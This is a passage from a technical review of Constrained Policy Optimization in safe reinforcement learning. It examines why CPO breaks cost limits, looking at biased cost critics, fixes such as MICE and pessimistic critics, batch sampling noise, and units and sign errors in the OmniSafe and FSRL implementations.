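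They do not explain the overestimate, but a likely cause is noise from unrelated later costs at $\lambda=1$. Random errors in thousands of gradient components do not cancel in the gradient's length, because their squares add up. The simplest robot's episodes lasted only 15 to 65 steps, against 500 or 1,000 for the others, so its estimates included far fewer unrelated costs.

When CPO overestimates the slope of the cost, it is too cautious below the limit and corrects too little above it. Suppose the limit is 25, the true slope is 10 and the estimated slope is 20. With a cost return of 20, CPO could move 0.5 towards higher cost but moves only 0.25. With a cost return of 30, it has to remove an excess of 5 and calculates that a step of 0.25 is enough, but that step lowers the cost by only 2.5, so the policy still violates the limit. Exactly at the limit, only the direction of the slope matters.

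The two errors make each other worse. In the earlier example, a tilted slope added 3 to the cost at every update and held the robot's cost at 28. If the slope is also twice as steep as it should be, each update removes only half of the excess. The cost then settles at 31, where each update removes 3 of the excess 6 and the tilt adds 3 back.

In Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a setting of 0.92 did nearly as well as 0.5, which is weak evidence that local critic errors did little harm there. At $\gamma=0.995$, the lower setting puts about six times as much weight on the critic's prediction for the next state, so an important local bias should have made it clearly worse. The result is less informative about errors that extend over long stretches of an episode, because they affect both settings similarly.

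### Measured underestimation in CPO

Gao and colleagues measured the critic's bias by comparing its predictions at various points in training with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The critic consistently underestimated the cost in several environments, both for CPO and for PID Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier also responds to how fast the cost is changing. The researchers conclude that underestimation is a key cause of constraint violations, because it makes dangerous states with high rewards appear safe.

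With 1,000 episodes per comparison, sampling noise is unlikely to explain a large and persistent gap. But the plots show a single gap for each method and environment over time, so they do not show whether the critic is too low everywhere or mostly near hazards. A uniform gap would leave the slope almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues also list only one value of $\lambda$ for their experiments, 0.95, and the table above shows that even a local error causes only a modest distortion at this value. Connecting the bias to the violations would require measuring the gap separately for states near hazards and states far from them.

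The explanation for the bias is less certain than the measurement of it. It starts from Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action by assuming the agent will choose the best available action next. When a cost limit is broken, the best action is the one with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and each prediction is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 6 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, so it averages 4.5, which is 0.5 too low even though the errors average zero. This bias then spreads because the prediction for one state is used as a training target for others.

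CPO's critic takes no minimum. It predicts the future cost of a state rather than of an action, and it learns from the costs that the policy actually incurred. Gao and colleagues extend their argument to methods that train a policy and a critic together. They point out that the policy update favors actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, so the predictions for the new policy will be too low. That is plausible for a single CPO update, but the new policy then collects a fresh batch with real costs, and the critic trains on that batch. The bias persists only if the critic fails to catch up before the next update exploits its new errors. Lag and slow learning of sparse costs could both cause this, and the measurements don't distinguish these causes from the effect of taking a minimum.

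### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an artificial cost near places where the robot has recently been unsafe. It works in four steps:

1. MICE stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. A fixed random projection first compresses each state to fewer dimensions, which speeds up the search and roughly preserves distances.
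2. For each new state, it finds the 10 nearest stored states. Each one contributes $\xi/(l^2+\xi)$, where $l$ is its distance from the new state and $\xi=0.001$.
3. The square root of the sum is the intrinsic cost, which MICE then normalizes.
4. The critic trains on the real cost plus the intrinsic cost multiplied by a factor $\beta$.

A state identical to ten stored ones has an intrinsic cost of about 3.2 before normalization. The cost drops to about 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from all ten, and to about 0.1 at a distance of 1. The extra cost therefore raises the critic's predictions mainly near stored hazardous states, where an underestimate would distort the slope of those predictions.

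The factor $\beta$ is meant to stop the critic from becoming too pessimistic. MICE compares the critic's prediction with the discounted cost along recorded trajectories, then raises $\beta$ if the prediction is too low and reduces it if too high. It also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$th update. At $\gamma=0.99$, this multiplier is below 0.01 after 500 updates, so the extra cost fades whether or not the bias has gone. Gao and colleagues need this decay to prove that the critic converges to the true values. Their proof also assumes a finite number of states and a separate table entry for each value, neither of which holds for a neural network.

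MICE was tested against other methods on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds. In the navigation tasks, MICE broke the limit much less than the other methods and earned similar or higher reward. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training.

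Gao and colleagues also compared a CPO-based version of MICE with plain CPO. Plain CPO exceeded the limit in a task where a wheeled robot drives to goals around hazards. The MICE version complied better with the limit in that task and in two harder button-pressing tasks, and the critic's bias also moved close to zero. All of these results are learning curves without a table of final costs, so they are better evidence of the improvement's direction than of its size.

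The improvement does not establish why CPO violated the limit. Like cost shaping, an additional cost around hazards would steer the robot away from them even if the critic had been accurate. Gao and colleagues tried to rule out that MICE is merely conservative by replacing the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. But this control is weak because a constant raises the estimated cost of every action equally, so like a uniform critic error it does not change the slope on average. A stricter test would add MICE's extra cost near hazards to an already accurate critic.

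Training two cost critics and using the higher prediction reduced the underestimation in PID Lagrangian on two goal tasks but did not eliminate it, and MICE had fewer violations. Using the higher prediction raises the estimate whatever the source of the bias, so this result does not identify the source either.

### Deliberately pessimistic critics

MICE tries to make the critic more accurate. The earlier *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. An extra term in the training objective raises the predictions for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data, so actions that the policy favors but has rarely tried look dangerous.

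The method uses this critic in two ways. The policy update replaces the usual cost advantage with the critic's overestimated one. It keeps a trust region but adjusts a multiplier gradually, as Lagrangian methods do. While collecting data, the robot checks each action before taking it. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, it draws another action from the policy, up to 100 times, and if none passes, it takes the least risky one.

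The resulting bound on the failure probability has the same trust-region term as CPO's bound. It adds a term for sampling error and subtracts $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the advantage. At $\gamma=0.99$, an average overestimate of 0.001 lowers the bound by 0.1. This is large for a probability but small compared with the trust-region term, unless the advantages are tiny.

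In five simulated tasks with wheeled, legged and arm robots, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods. CPO also eventually reached nearly zero failures per episode, but the conservative method got there much sooner. Part of its lead may come from the action check, which CPO lacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pessimism. Failures still occurred when the permitted probability of failure was zero, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training, before it had learned to be reliably pessimistic.

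Most later work on pessimistic critics concerns off-policy methods, which reuse data from many earlier policies. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared the cost critic of an off-policy Lagrangian method with the average of 100 test episodes. They found that the critic severely underestimated cost and that the policy complied poorly with the cost limit. The explanation by minimization fits this method better than it fits CPO, because the critic predicts the cost of individual actions, the policy is trained to pick actions with low predictions, and those predictions are used in the critic's next training targets.

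Wu and colleagues train several critics from different starting weights and estimate cost as the mean prediction plus $k$ standard deviations. If three critics predict 2, 3 and 4 and $k$ is 2, the estimate is about 4.6. The predictions tend to differ most where data are scarce, so the method discourages actions whose cost is uncertain. This lowers reward because the policy also avoids some safe actions. Wu and colleagues therefore add a quadratic penalty that keeps the policy close to the cost limit, so that data accumulate there and the predictions converge. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of upper estimate for learning from a fixed dataset, even though it narrows the set of allowed policies.

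Both works argue that costs need more accurate critics than rewards do. An inaccurate reward critic is still useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but a Lagrangian method that compares predicted cost with a limit can move its multiplier the wrong way after a small error. CPO avoids this failure when it measures the excess over the limit from recorded episodes. Its cost critic must still do more than rank actions correctly, because halving every cost advantage preserves the ranking but halves the change in cost that CPO predicts. For example, if the cost return is 20 and the true slope is 10, CPO would take a step of 1 for which the predicted cost return would be 25, but the actual cost return would be 30.

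Li and colleagues continue this line of work with critics that each predict quantiles of the future cost. They pool the quantiles and discard the lowest ones, which counteracts underestimation. Their method also uses the predicted cost to limit how far the robot explores, and they warn that this limit fails when the critic is unreliable, especially early in training.

A pessimistic cost critic would not necessarily make CPO safer. If the critic multiplied every cost advantage by 1.5, CPO would predict that each step changes the cost 1.5 times as much as it really does. With an excess of 5 and a true slope of 10, it would take a step of 0.33 instead of the 0.5 needed, leaving the robot 1.7 over the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same critic would penalize cost more heavily and correct more strongly.

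## Sampling noise in the estimated cost

Even with a perfect cost critic, CPO would have only a noisy estimate of how far its policy is from the cost limit, because the limit applies to the expected cost, while CPO measures the average cost over one batch of episodes.

### Thirty episodes

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each batch for the simpler Safety Gym robots, Point and Car, has 30 episodes. If the cost of a single episode has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $N$ episodes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If $\sigma$ is 30, the standard error for a batch is about 5.5. A policy with a true cost of 27 would then break the limit of 25, but its measured cost would be 25 or less in about 36% of batches.

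Ray and colleagues do not report the standard deviation, but 30 is a plausible value. In the experiments by Eckel and colleagues described earlier, the final TRPO-Lagrangian policies had an average cost of 27.07, and the worst half of their episodes averaged 49.0, so the better half averaged about 5.1. With that gap, the standard deviation must be at least 22, even if costs did not vary within each half. The same calculation gives at least 42.6 for the CPO policies, which had a higher average cost. These figures are rough because each policy was tested on ten episodes.

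Episode costs vary this much because unsafe steps come in clumps. If each step had an independent 2.5% chance of incurring a cost, the standard deviation would be about 5. But a robot that drives into a hazard stays there for many steps. If each crossing takes 20 steps and an episode has 1.25 crossings on average, at random times, the standard deviation is about 22. The random layouts add to the spread, since some episodes have several hazards on the route and others have none.

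### What an error in the excess does

Suppose a policy's true cost is at the limit of 25 and one update can change the predicted cost by at most 5, as in the earlier example with a slope of 10 and steps of up to 0.5. With a standard error of 5.5, the measured cost is above 30 in about 18% of batches, so no step in the trust region appears to meet the limit and CPO takes a recovery step. In another 18% of batches, the measured cost is below 20, so the whole trust region appears safe and CPO ignores the cost constraint. In the remaining batches, CPO corrects for a nonexistent excess or uses up nonexistent slack.

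These errors roughly cancel over many updates. If CPO fully corrects for a measured excess, the new policy's true cost is 25 minus the measurement error, so it is above the limit as often as below it. Extreme batches may even lower the cost on balance, because a recovery step reduces it as steeply as possible, while a step that ignores the constraint raises it only to the extent that reward and cost conflict. Noise in $c$ therefore explains a run that keeps crossing the limit by 5 or so, but not one that settles at 40.

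Noise also inflates any score that counts only positive excess, such as Ray and colleagues' violation score, which is scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. A policy whose true cost is exactly at the limit has an average positive excess of about 2.2 when measured on 30 episodes. Noise could account for part of the two Lagrangian methods' scores of 0.018 and 0.026 over all 18 constrained tasks. It is far too small to explain CPO's score of 0.593, because unconstrained agents exceeded the limit by tens of cost units or more.

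### Why compliant-looking steps are worse than they look

Noise in the slope $b$ does not cancel in the same way, because CPO picks the step with the most reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. Each estimated cost is the true cost plus an error, and this selection favors steps with negative errors. The chosen step's true cost is therefore higher, on average, than its estimated cost.

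The closed-form solution shows how this works. Let the estimated slope be $\hat b=b+e$, where $e$ is a random error that averages zero. When the cost constraint is active, the step is

$$x=\eta H^{-1}(g-\nu\hat b)$$

where $\nu$ is the multiplier on cost and $\eta$ scales the step to fit the trust region. The true change in cost is $b^{T}x=\hat b^{T}x-e^{T}x$. If $e$ is unrelated to $g$, and $\eta$ and $\nu$ are treated as fixed, then averaging over the noise gives

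$$\mathbb{E}\left[b^{T}x-\hat b^{T}x\right]=\eta\,\nu\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{T}H^{-1}e\right]$$

The right side is always positive. The step moves against the whole estimated slope, including the error, and the part of CPO's predicted cost reduction that comes from moving against the error does not happen.

Suppose the true slope has length 10, steps have length 0.5, and the cosine between the directions of steepest reward and steepest cost is 0.6. Suppose also that the measured excess is exact and that the slope error is spread over thousands of parameters, so it is almost perpendicular to both directions. The error's length halves each time the batch size quadruples.

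| Batch size | Length of the slope error | True cost added by a step predicted to add none | Share of a measured excess removed | Cost settles at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 100% | 25.0 |
| 4 times the baseline | 5 | 0.7 | 80% | 25.9 |
| Baseline | 10 | 1.7 | 50% | 28.0 |
| A quarter of the baseline | 20 | 2.5 | 20% | 33.3 |

Noise thus tilts the slope and makes it look too long, the same two errors that the previous section traced to the critic. Together, these errors keep the cost above the limit even though no estimate is biased. In this example, each fourfold increase in batch size cuts the lasting excess to about a third but only halves the standard error of the measured cost.

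The example's noise level is an assumption, but it seems realistic for $\lambda=1$, since Achiam and colleagues greatly overestimated the slope's length in that setting. An error as long as the slope makes the estimate about 41% too long.

The errors in $g$ and $b$ are also related, because both come from the same recorded actions. If some actions happened to earn high reward without running into a hazard, they look good on both reward and cost, and CPO makes them more likely, which strengthens the selection effect. The effect is weaker if lucky rewards tend to come with unlucky costs.

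### Noise in the matrix H

Sampling also affects the conjugate gradient method, which uses a matrix $H$ estimated from the batch. The Point robot has two actuators, so each recorded state contributes at most two directions to the part of $H$ for the network's weights. A batch of 30,000 states therefore covers at most 60,000 directions, fewer than the 65,536 weights between the two hidden layers. The estimated KL divergence does not change in the directions that the batch misses.

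If the estimates of $g$ and $b$ use the same states as the estimate of $H$, they have no components in the directions that the estimated $H$ misses. OmniSafe (2023), a software library that includes an implementation of CPO, has an optional setting that reduces computation by using only every $n$th state for the products with $H$. The estimates of $g$ and $b$ can then point partly in directions that the estimated $H$ misses.

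Sampling errors in $b$ have more effect in directions where the policy barely responds, because multiplying by $H^{-1}$ enlarges them. If $H$ is 0.08 in one direction and 0.0008 in another, the same error in $b$ has 100 times more effect on the step in the second direction. OmniSafe stops the conjugate gradient method after a set number of iterations, which tends to leave such directions mostly unresolved. The two products with $H^{-1}$ are then inexact, so the step may not meet even the estimated cost constraint. The line search can detect that mismatch, but not the sampling errors.

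### Episodes per batch in the 2017 tests

Achiam and colleagues' experiments used many more episodes per batch, mostly because their episodes were shorter. The Circle tasks have the safe zone described earlier. In the Gather tasks, a robot collects apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it picks up.

| Task | Steps per batch | Steps per episode | Episodes per batch | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
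| Point-Gather | 50,000 | 15 | 3,333 | 0.1 |
| Point-Circle | 50,000 | 50–65 | 769–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Ant-Gather | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Safety Gym, Doggo | 60,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 25 |
| Safety Gym, Point and Car | 30,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 25 |

The two tasks in which CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, Point-Gather and Point-Circle, have the most episodes per batch, as one would expect if noise were an important cause of violations.

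The other tasks fit less well. Achiam and colleagues report that CPO also approximately enforced the limit in Humanoid-Circle, where a batch has only 50 episodes. At the same standard deviation, the standard error with 50 episodes is only 23% smaller than with 30. In Ant-Gather, if the robot picks up bombs at random times, averaging 0.2 per episode, the standard error is about 16% of the limit, compared with 22% for Safety Gym at the assumed standard deviation of 30.

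Episodes may have varied less in the 2017 experiments by Achiam and colleagues. The Circle tasks have a fixed geometry, while Safety Gym redraws the hazards for each episode. Achiam and colleagues also used cost shaping, which smooths out rare costs, in every task except Point-Gather.

The published CPO curves also hide some noise because each is an average over 5 runs for the Point robot and 10 for the others. If ten runs each fluctuate independently by 5.5, their average fluctuates by only about 1.7. Averaging would not hide a lasting excess over the cost limit, though, so the small excess in those curves is evidence that CPO did well. The number of episodes per batch is one of several possible reasons for that.

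### Averaging over earlier policies

An algorithm can reduce the noise in $c$ without collecting more data by averaging costs over several batches. OmniSafe's version of CPO calculates the slope from the current batch but gets the average episode cost from the library's logger. By default, the logger discards its values after each batch. If a quantity has a window length, the logger keeps that many recent values and averages them. With a window longer than one batch, the measured excess includes episodes from earlier policies. FSRL, another library with a version of CPO, takes the average cost from training statistics that it receives before each update.

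For runs of 10 million steps, the benchmark settings in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* use batches of 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes at Safety Gym's episode length. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of the batch mean is 6.7. Averaging over the last 100 episodes would cover five batches and reduce the standard error to 3.0, but the average episode in the window would be two updates old. If the cost is rising by 5 per update, a policy with a true cost of 30 would have a measured cost of 20 on average.

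Such a delay can cause oscillation even without noise. Suppose the limit is 25, the true cost has been 30 for five updates, and each CPO update now removes exactly the measured excess or uses up exactly the measured slack. The first correction brings the true cost to 25, but the window still averages 29, so CPO removes another 4. The true cost falls to 18.8 before the measured cost drops below the limit. CPO then uses the apparent slack, and five updates later the true cost is 31.6, higher than at the start.

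The problem would be worse in short runs. For runs of 1 million steps, the suggested batch is 2,048 steps. OmniSafe records a cost only when an episode finishes, so a single simulated robot contributes two episode costs per batch, and their mean has a standard error of about 21. A window of 100 episodes would make the measurement usable, but it would cover 50 of the run's 500 updates.

### Evidence on batch size

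None of the studies discussed here varies only the batch size when training CPO. The closest evidence comes from Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on learning without constraints, where TRPO's surrogate predicted the true reward much better with far more data.

Milosevic and colleagues note that CPO's guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many samples. They did not analyze their own trust-region method with finite samples either, but they tested its sensitivity to noise. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot must obey a speed limit, they added random errors of increasing size to the cost critic's predictions. The cost regret, which adds up any cost above the limit across all updates, rose with the size of the errors, and the final reward fell slightly when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5.

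This confirms that noise alone can increase violations, but not that it keeps the cost above the limit, because swings around the limit also raise the cost regret. The errors were in the critic's predictions, so the test is better evidence about the slope than about the measured cost.

Ray and colleagues used 60 episodes per batch for Doggo, their four-legged robot, and 30 for the others. CPO's violation score was still 1.065 for Doggo, worse than unconstrained PPO, against 0.353 for Point and 0.361 for Car. Larger batches may still help, since Doggo is much harder to control, but doubling the batch was not enough to make up for that difficulty.

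### The price of more episodes

More episodes per update would reduce the noise in the measured cost and the slope, but a fixed budget of environment steps then allows fewer updates. For a run of 10 million steps, a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 30:

| Episodes per update | Standard error | Chance that a true cost of 27 measures 25 or less | Updates in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 | 36% | 333 |
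| 120 | 2.7 | 23% | 83 |
| 480 | 1.4 | 7% | 20 |
| 900 | 1.0 | 2% | 11 |

A batch needs about 610 episodes for this policy's measured cost to exceed 25 in 95% of cases. With 900 episodes per update and the usual trust-region radius, the run's eleven updates can shift the mean action in a typical state by at most 1.6 standard deviations in total, which is probably too little to learn a hard task. A larger radius would allow more movement but increase the errors from the linear approximation.

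Larger batches also delay corrections. The robot in the earlier example needed seven updates to come down from a cost of 60. Those updates take 210,000 steps with 30 episodes per update, but 840,000 steps with 120. Training against a lower limit avoids this delay but sacrifices some reward. Achiam and colleagues give sampling error as one of their reasons for constraining an upper bound on the cost.

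## Line search, recovery steps and units in published code

After CPO estimates the excess and the slope, it must choose a kind of step and decide whether to accept it. Two open-source libraries, OmniSafe and FSRL, implement these decisions. Their rules are looser than the theory when a policy is already over its limit, and both libraries mix two scales of cost.

### Choosing the kind of step

The code first checks whether any policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit. Achiam and colleagues derive this check in their appendix. The shortest step that brings the predicted cost exactly to the limit is $x=-cH^{-1}b/s$, where $s=b^{T}H^{-1}b$. This step has $x^{T}Hx=c^2/s$, and the trust region requires $x^{T}Hx\le 2\delta$. If $c^2/s$ is larger than $2\delta$, one update cannot reach the limit, whether the current policy is above or below it.

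The previous section's example illustrates the possible outcomes. The cost limit is 25, the cost gradient has length 10, a full step has length 0.5, and the cosine of the angle between the reward and cost gradients is 0.6. If the reward gradient also has length 10, a full step changes the predicted cost and the predicted reward by at most 5 each.

| Measured cost | Situation | Step | Predicted cost | Predicted reward change |
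|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Every policy in the trust region meets the limit | Plain TRPO step that ignores cost | 18 | +5.0 |
| 24 | Only some policies meet it | Best step for reward that ends at the limit | 25 | +4.5 |
| 28 | The current policy is over the limit, but some policies in reach meet it | Best step for reward that removes the excess | 25 | +1.4 |
| 40 | No policy in reach meets it | Recovery step | 35 | −3.0 |

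OmniSafe also takes a plain TRPO step if the policy is below the limit and the cost slope is almost zero. It logs the cases in the bottom two rows as recovery attempts, although only the last ignores reward.

The recovery step uses the whole trust region to lower the predicted cost:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{T}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b$$

Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction as a limiting case. As the policy's cost rises further above the limit, fewer policies in the trust region comply, and the best compliant step gets closer to the recovery direction.

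This rule narrows down the explanations for a large, lasting excess. With the standard error of 5.5 assumed earlier, a policy whose true cost is 40 would measure above 30, and so trigger a recovery step, in about 97% of batches. If each of these steps lowered the cost by close to 5, the policy would comply after about three updates. A run therefore settles at 40 because its recovery steps do not lower the true cost or because the line search keeps rejecting them, not because it is trading safety for reward.

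### The acceptance tests

OmniSafe tries the full step first and shortens it to 80% of its length after each failure, for up to 20 tries. The last try is 1.4% of the original length. The code accepts the first candidate that passes three tests:

1. The average KL divergence from the old policy is at most $\delta$.
2. The surrogate reward is no lower than before. The code skips this test if the measured cost is at or above the limit.
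3. The surrogate cost rises by at most $\max(-c,0)$.

If the policy's cost is 1 below the limit, the third test lets the surrogate cost rise by up to 1. If the policy's cost is over the limit by any amount, the test requires only that the surrogate cost not rise.

The pseudocode in Achiam and colleagues' paper is stricter, requiring the new policy to satisfy the estimated cost constraint. From a cost of 28, the surrogate would have to fall by at least 3. This rule could leave the policy stuck. Suppose the linear model predicts a fall of 3 but the curved surrogate falls by only 2.5. Shorter steps reduce the cost even less, so every candidate would fail and the cost would stay at 28. The rule could hardly ever accept a recovery step, since the algorithm takes one when no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit.

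The looser rule accepts steps that barely lower the surrogate cost. Suppose a full step is predicted to lower it by 3, but the surrogate's curvature adds back 2.9. The surrogate cost then falls by only 0.1, and the step still passes if the KL divergence is small enough. A step half as long would have lowered the surrogate cost by about 0.8, but the search stops at the longest candidate that passes.

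### One update from each side of the limit

Suppose that, at full length, the surrogate cost ends up 0.5 above the linear prediction, the surrogate reward ends up 0.5 below it, and the KL divergence is 0.011 instead of 0.01. The two surrogate errors and the KL divergence shrink with the square of the step. With all costs on one scale, the line search then proceeds as follows:

| Starting cost | Step length | KL divergence (at most 0.01) | Surrogate reward change | Surrogate cost change | Result |
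|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 0.011 | +4.0 | +1.50 | Fails on KL and cost |
| 24 | 80% | 0.0070 | +3.3 | +1.12 | Fails on cost |
| 24 | 64% | 0.0045 | +2.7 | +0.84 | Passes |
| 28 | 100% | 0.011 | +0.9 | −2.50 | Fails on KL |
| 28 | 80% | 0.0070 | +0.8 | −2.08 | Passes |

If the policy starts at a cost of 24, its surrogate cost may rise by at most 1, and the line search accepts a step that ends at about 24.8. If it starts at 28, the search accepts a step that ends at about 25.9, which is still over the limit.

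The line search corrects the nonlinearity in this example, but it cannot detect a wrong cost advantage. The surrogate cost is the average, over the recorded actions, of the cost advantage times the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Each candidate changes these ratios but not the advantages. Earlier, a biased critic gave a risky move a cost advantage of −0.96 when the true value was +3. Making this move more likely lowers the surrogate cost at every step length, so the candidate passes the cost test although the true cost rises.

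An error in the measured excess also distorts the test. If the limit is 25 and the true cost is 28, but 30 sampled episodes happen to average 24, the code allows the surrogate cost to rise by 1 when it should not allow any rise.

### When every candidate fails

If all 20 candidates fail, OmniSafe keeps the old policy. This is reasonable if the old policy meets the cost limit. But a policy with a cost of 40 per episode will take about 800 more unsafe steps in the next batch of 20 episodes. That batch also provides new estimates, so the next search may succeed.

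Recovery steps should seldom fail this way. They move against the estimated cost slope, so a short enough step lowers the surrogate cost, and 1.4% of the full length is usually short enough. The one exception in the code is when the KL divergence comes out as infinite or undefined. The loop then moves on to the next try without shortening the step, so it repeats the same candidate until the tries run out.

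FSRL's line search tries ten candidates and never restores the old parameters, so if all ten fail, the last rejected candidate becomes the new policy.

### Three scales for one limit

The discounted cost return in CPO's theory and the undiscounted episode total that Ray and colleagues use are easy to convert if the cost is spread evenly over 1,000 steps:

| Quantity | Per episode | Per step | Discounted, $\gamma=0.99$ |
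|---|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 25 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Excess of a policy with a cost of 28 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Largest change one update can make in the example | 5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The excess and the surrogate cost can use the units in any column, as long as both use the same one. The theory multiplies the surrogate's average advantage by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which puts it on the discounted scale. A program that works with episode totals could instead divide the excess by the episode length.

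OmniSafe's update calculates $c$ as the average episode total minus the limit, but it averages the surrogate cost and its slope over steps. If the cost advantages enter the update in ordinary cost units, $c$ is 1,000 times too large relative to everything the code compares it with.

At a cost of 28, the code then compares an excess of 3 with a largest possible change of 0.005, so it treats every policy within reach as over the limit and takes a recovery step. At 24, it compares a slack of 1 with the same 0.005, so it treats the whole trust region as safe and ignores cost. The acceptance test doesn't help, because it lets the surrogate cost rise by 1 per step, which is 1,000 per episode. The rows for 24 and 28 in the first table almost never apply.

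The update now maximizes reward when the cost is below the limit and minimizes cost when it is above. In the example, a plain TRPO step raises the cost by 3 and a recovery step lowers it by 5. With exact measurements and no curvature, a cost that starts at 24.5 goes to 27.5, 22.5, 25.5, 20.5, 23.5, 26.5, 21.5 and back to 24.5. These eight policies have an average cost of 24, and three exceed the limit. The reward rises by 2 per update on average, while a CPO update with consistent units would gain 4 at the limit.

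The mismatch therefore lowers reward and makes the cost swing, but it does not explain why the cost would stay above the limit. It could even bring a persistently high cost down. In the earlier example, where a tilted slope held the cost at 28, the switch would trigger a full recovery step and bring the policy below the limit, as long as the estimated slope still pointed roughly the right way.

FSRL also subtracts the limit from an episode cost, but by default it divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation. A KL divergence of 0.01 can shift the average of a quantity scaled this way by at most about 0.14. An update therefore appears able to reach the limit of 25 only if the measured cost is between about 24.86 and 25.14. If the policy is exactly at the limit and the standard error is 5.5, the measured cost falls in that range in about 2% of batches.

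### A sign error behind the units error

OmniSafe's code has a second fault, which the units mismatch hides. In the two middle rows of the first table, CPO needs the cost multiplier $\nu$. When $g$ points towards higher reward and $b$ towards higher cost, the solution is

$$\nu=\frac{\max(0,\ \lambda c+r)}{s},\qquad r=g^{T}H^{-1}b$$

where $1/\lambda$ scales the step to fit the trust region. Achiam and colleagues' appendix has $\lambda c-r$ instead, because it solves a minimization problem, in which $g$ points towards lower reward. OmniSafe keeps the minus sign but uses a $g$ that points towards higher reward.

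When every quantity in the example is on one scale, a policy with a cost of 28 should get a multiplier of 1.2 and a step that lowers the cost by 3. The code's formula gives a multiplier of 0, so the step is a plain TRPO step that raises the predicted cost by 3. All 20 candidates would fail the cost test, and the policy's cost would stay at 28.

The code rarely reaches this formula, because the units mismatch puts nearly every update in one of the outer rows. Correcting only the units would make OmniSafe's CPO worse for policies slightly above the cost limit. FSRL also reverses the sign of the cost gradient, which makes the same formula correct.

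*OmniSafe (2023)*, the library's paper, reports tests in Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks to confirm that the algorithms match the original papers' results. The scores could match despite either fault, because a switch also keeps the average cost near the limit.

### Other differences between the libraries

| | OmniSafe | FSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tries, each 80% of the last | 20 | 10 |
| Shortest candidate | 1.4% of the first | 13% of the first |
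| Length of the first candidate | From the closed-form solution | Always 1 |
| Surrogate reward, when tested | Must not fall | Must rise |
| Policy after a failed search | The old policy | The last rejected candidate |

FSRL starts its line search from a fixed step length, so only the line search keeps the step inside the trust region. In the running example, a step of length 1 has a KL divergence of 0.04, and the fifth candidate, of length 0.41, is the first inside the trust region. If the policy were more sensitive, with $H$ equal to 2 instead of 0.08, even the tenth candidate would have a KL divergence of 0.018. All ten would fail, and training would continue with a policy outside the trust region that may also have failed the cost test.

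These faults matter for comparisons that use the two libraries, but they cannot explain CPO's scores in the 2019 benchmark. Those scores came from separate code, identified in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement as Safety Starter Agents.

### What rescaling does not fix

Dividing the excess by the episode length puts it on the same scale as the surrogate but does not correct for discounting. If a robot spends 25 consecutive steps in a hazard, the discounted cost return at $\gamma=0.99$ is about 22 when this happens at the start of the episode and about 0.15 when it happens from step 500. The benchmark cost is 25 in both cases. Under the equivalent discounted limit of 2.5, the early crossing would violate the constraint, but many late ones would be allowed.

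The libraries avoid this problem when they measure the excess, because they use episode totals, but the slope still depends on discounted advantages. At FSRL's default of $\gamma=0.99$, if the robot's choice of route leads it through a hazard 300 steps later, the slope includes only about 5% of that cost.

Discounted and undiscounted costs are nearly equal in short episodes. At the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used, a cost spread evenly over a 15-step episode, as in Point-Gather, keeps 97% of its value after discounting. It keeps 86% over 65 steps, as in the longest Point-Circle episodes, but only 20% over Safety Gym's 1,000 steps.

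## The 2017 and 2019 experiments and why they disagree

Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the 2017 CPO paper and the 2019 Safety Gym benchmark, but their results for CPO differ. The 2017 experiments compared CPO with a Lagrangian method on five tasks. CPO kept to its cost limits and held the cost closer to them than the Lagrangian method did. Safety Gym repeated the comparison on 18 new tasks, where the Lagrangian methods mostly complied and CPO exceeded nearly all of its limits.

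### Five tasks in 2017

Achiam and colleagues used two kinds of task, Circle and Gather, and three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They trained every combination except the humanoid on Gather.

In the Circle tasks, the reward grows with the robot's speed around a target circle and shrinks with its distance from that circle. The safe zone is a straight strip through the middle, and each step outside it incurs a cost of 1. For the point mass, the circle has a radius of 15 and the strip extends 2.5 to either side of the center line, so a robot that follows the circle spends most of its time outside the strip. The best compliant route runs along the strip's two edges.

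In the Gather tasks, each apple earns a reward of 10 and each bomb adds 1 to the cost. The point mass has two apples and eight bombs, and its cost limit of 0.1 allows an average of one bomb every ten episodes. The ant has eight of each, and if it falls over, it loses 10 reward and the episode ends.

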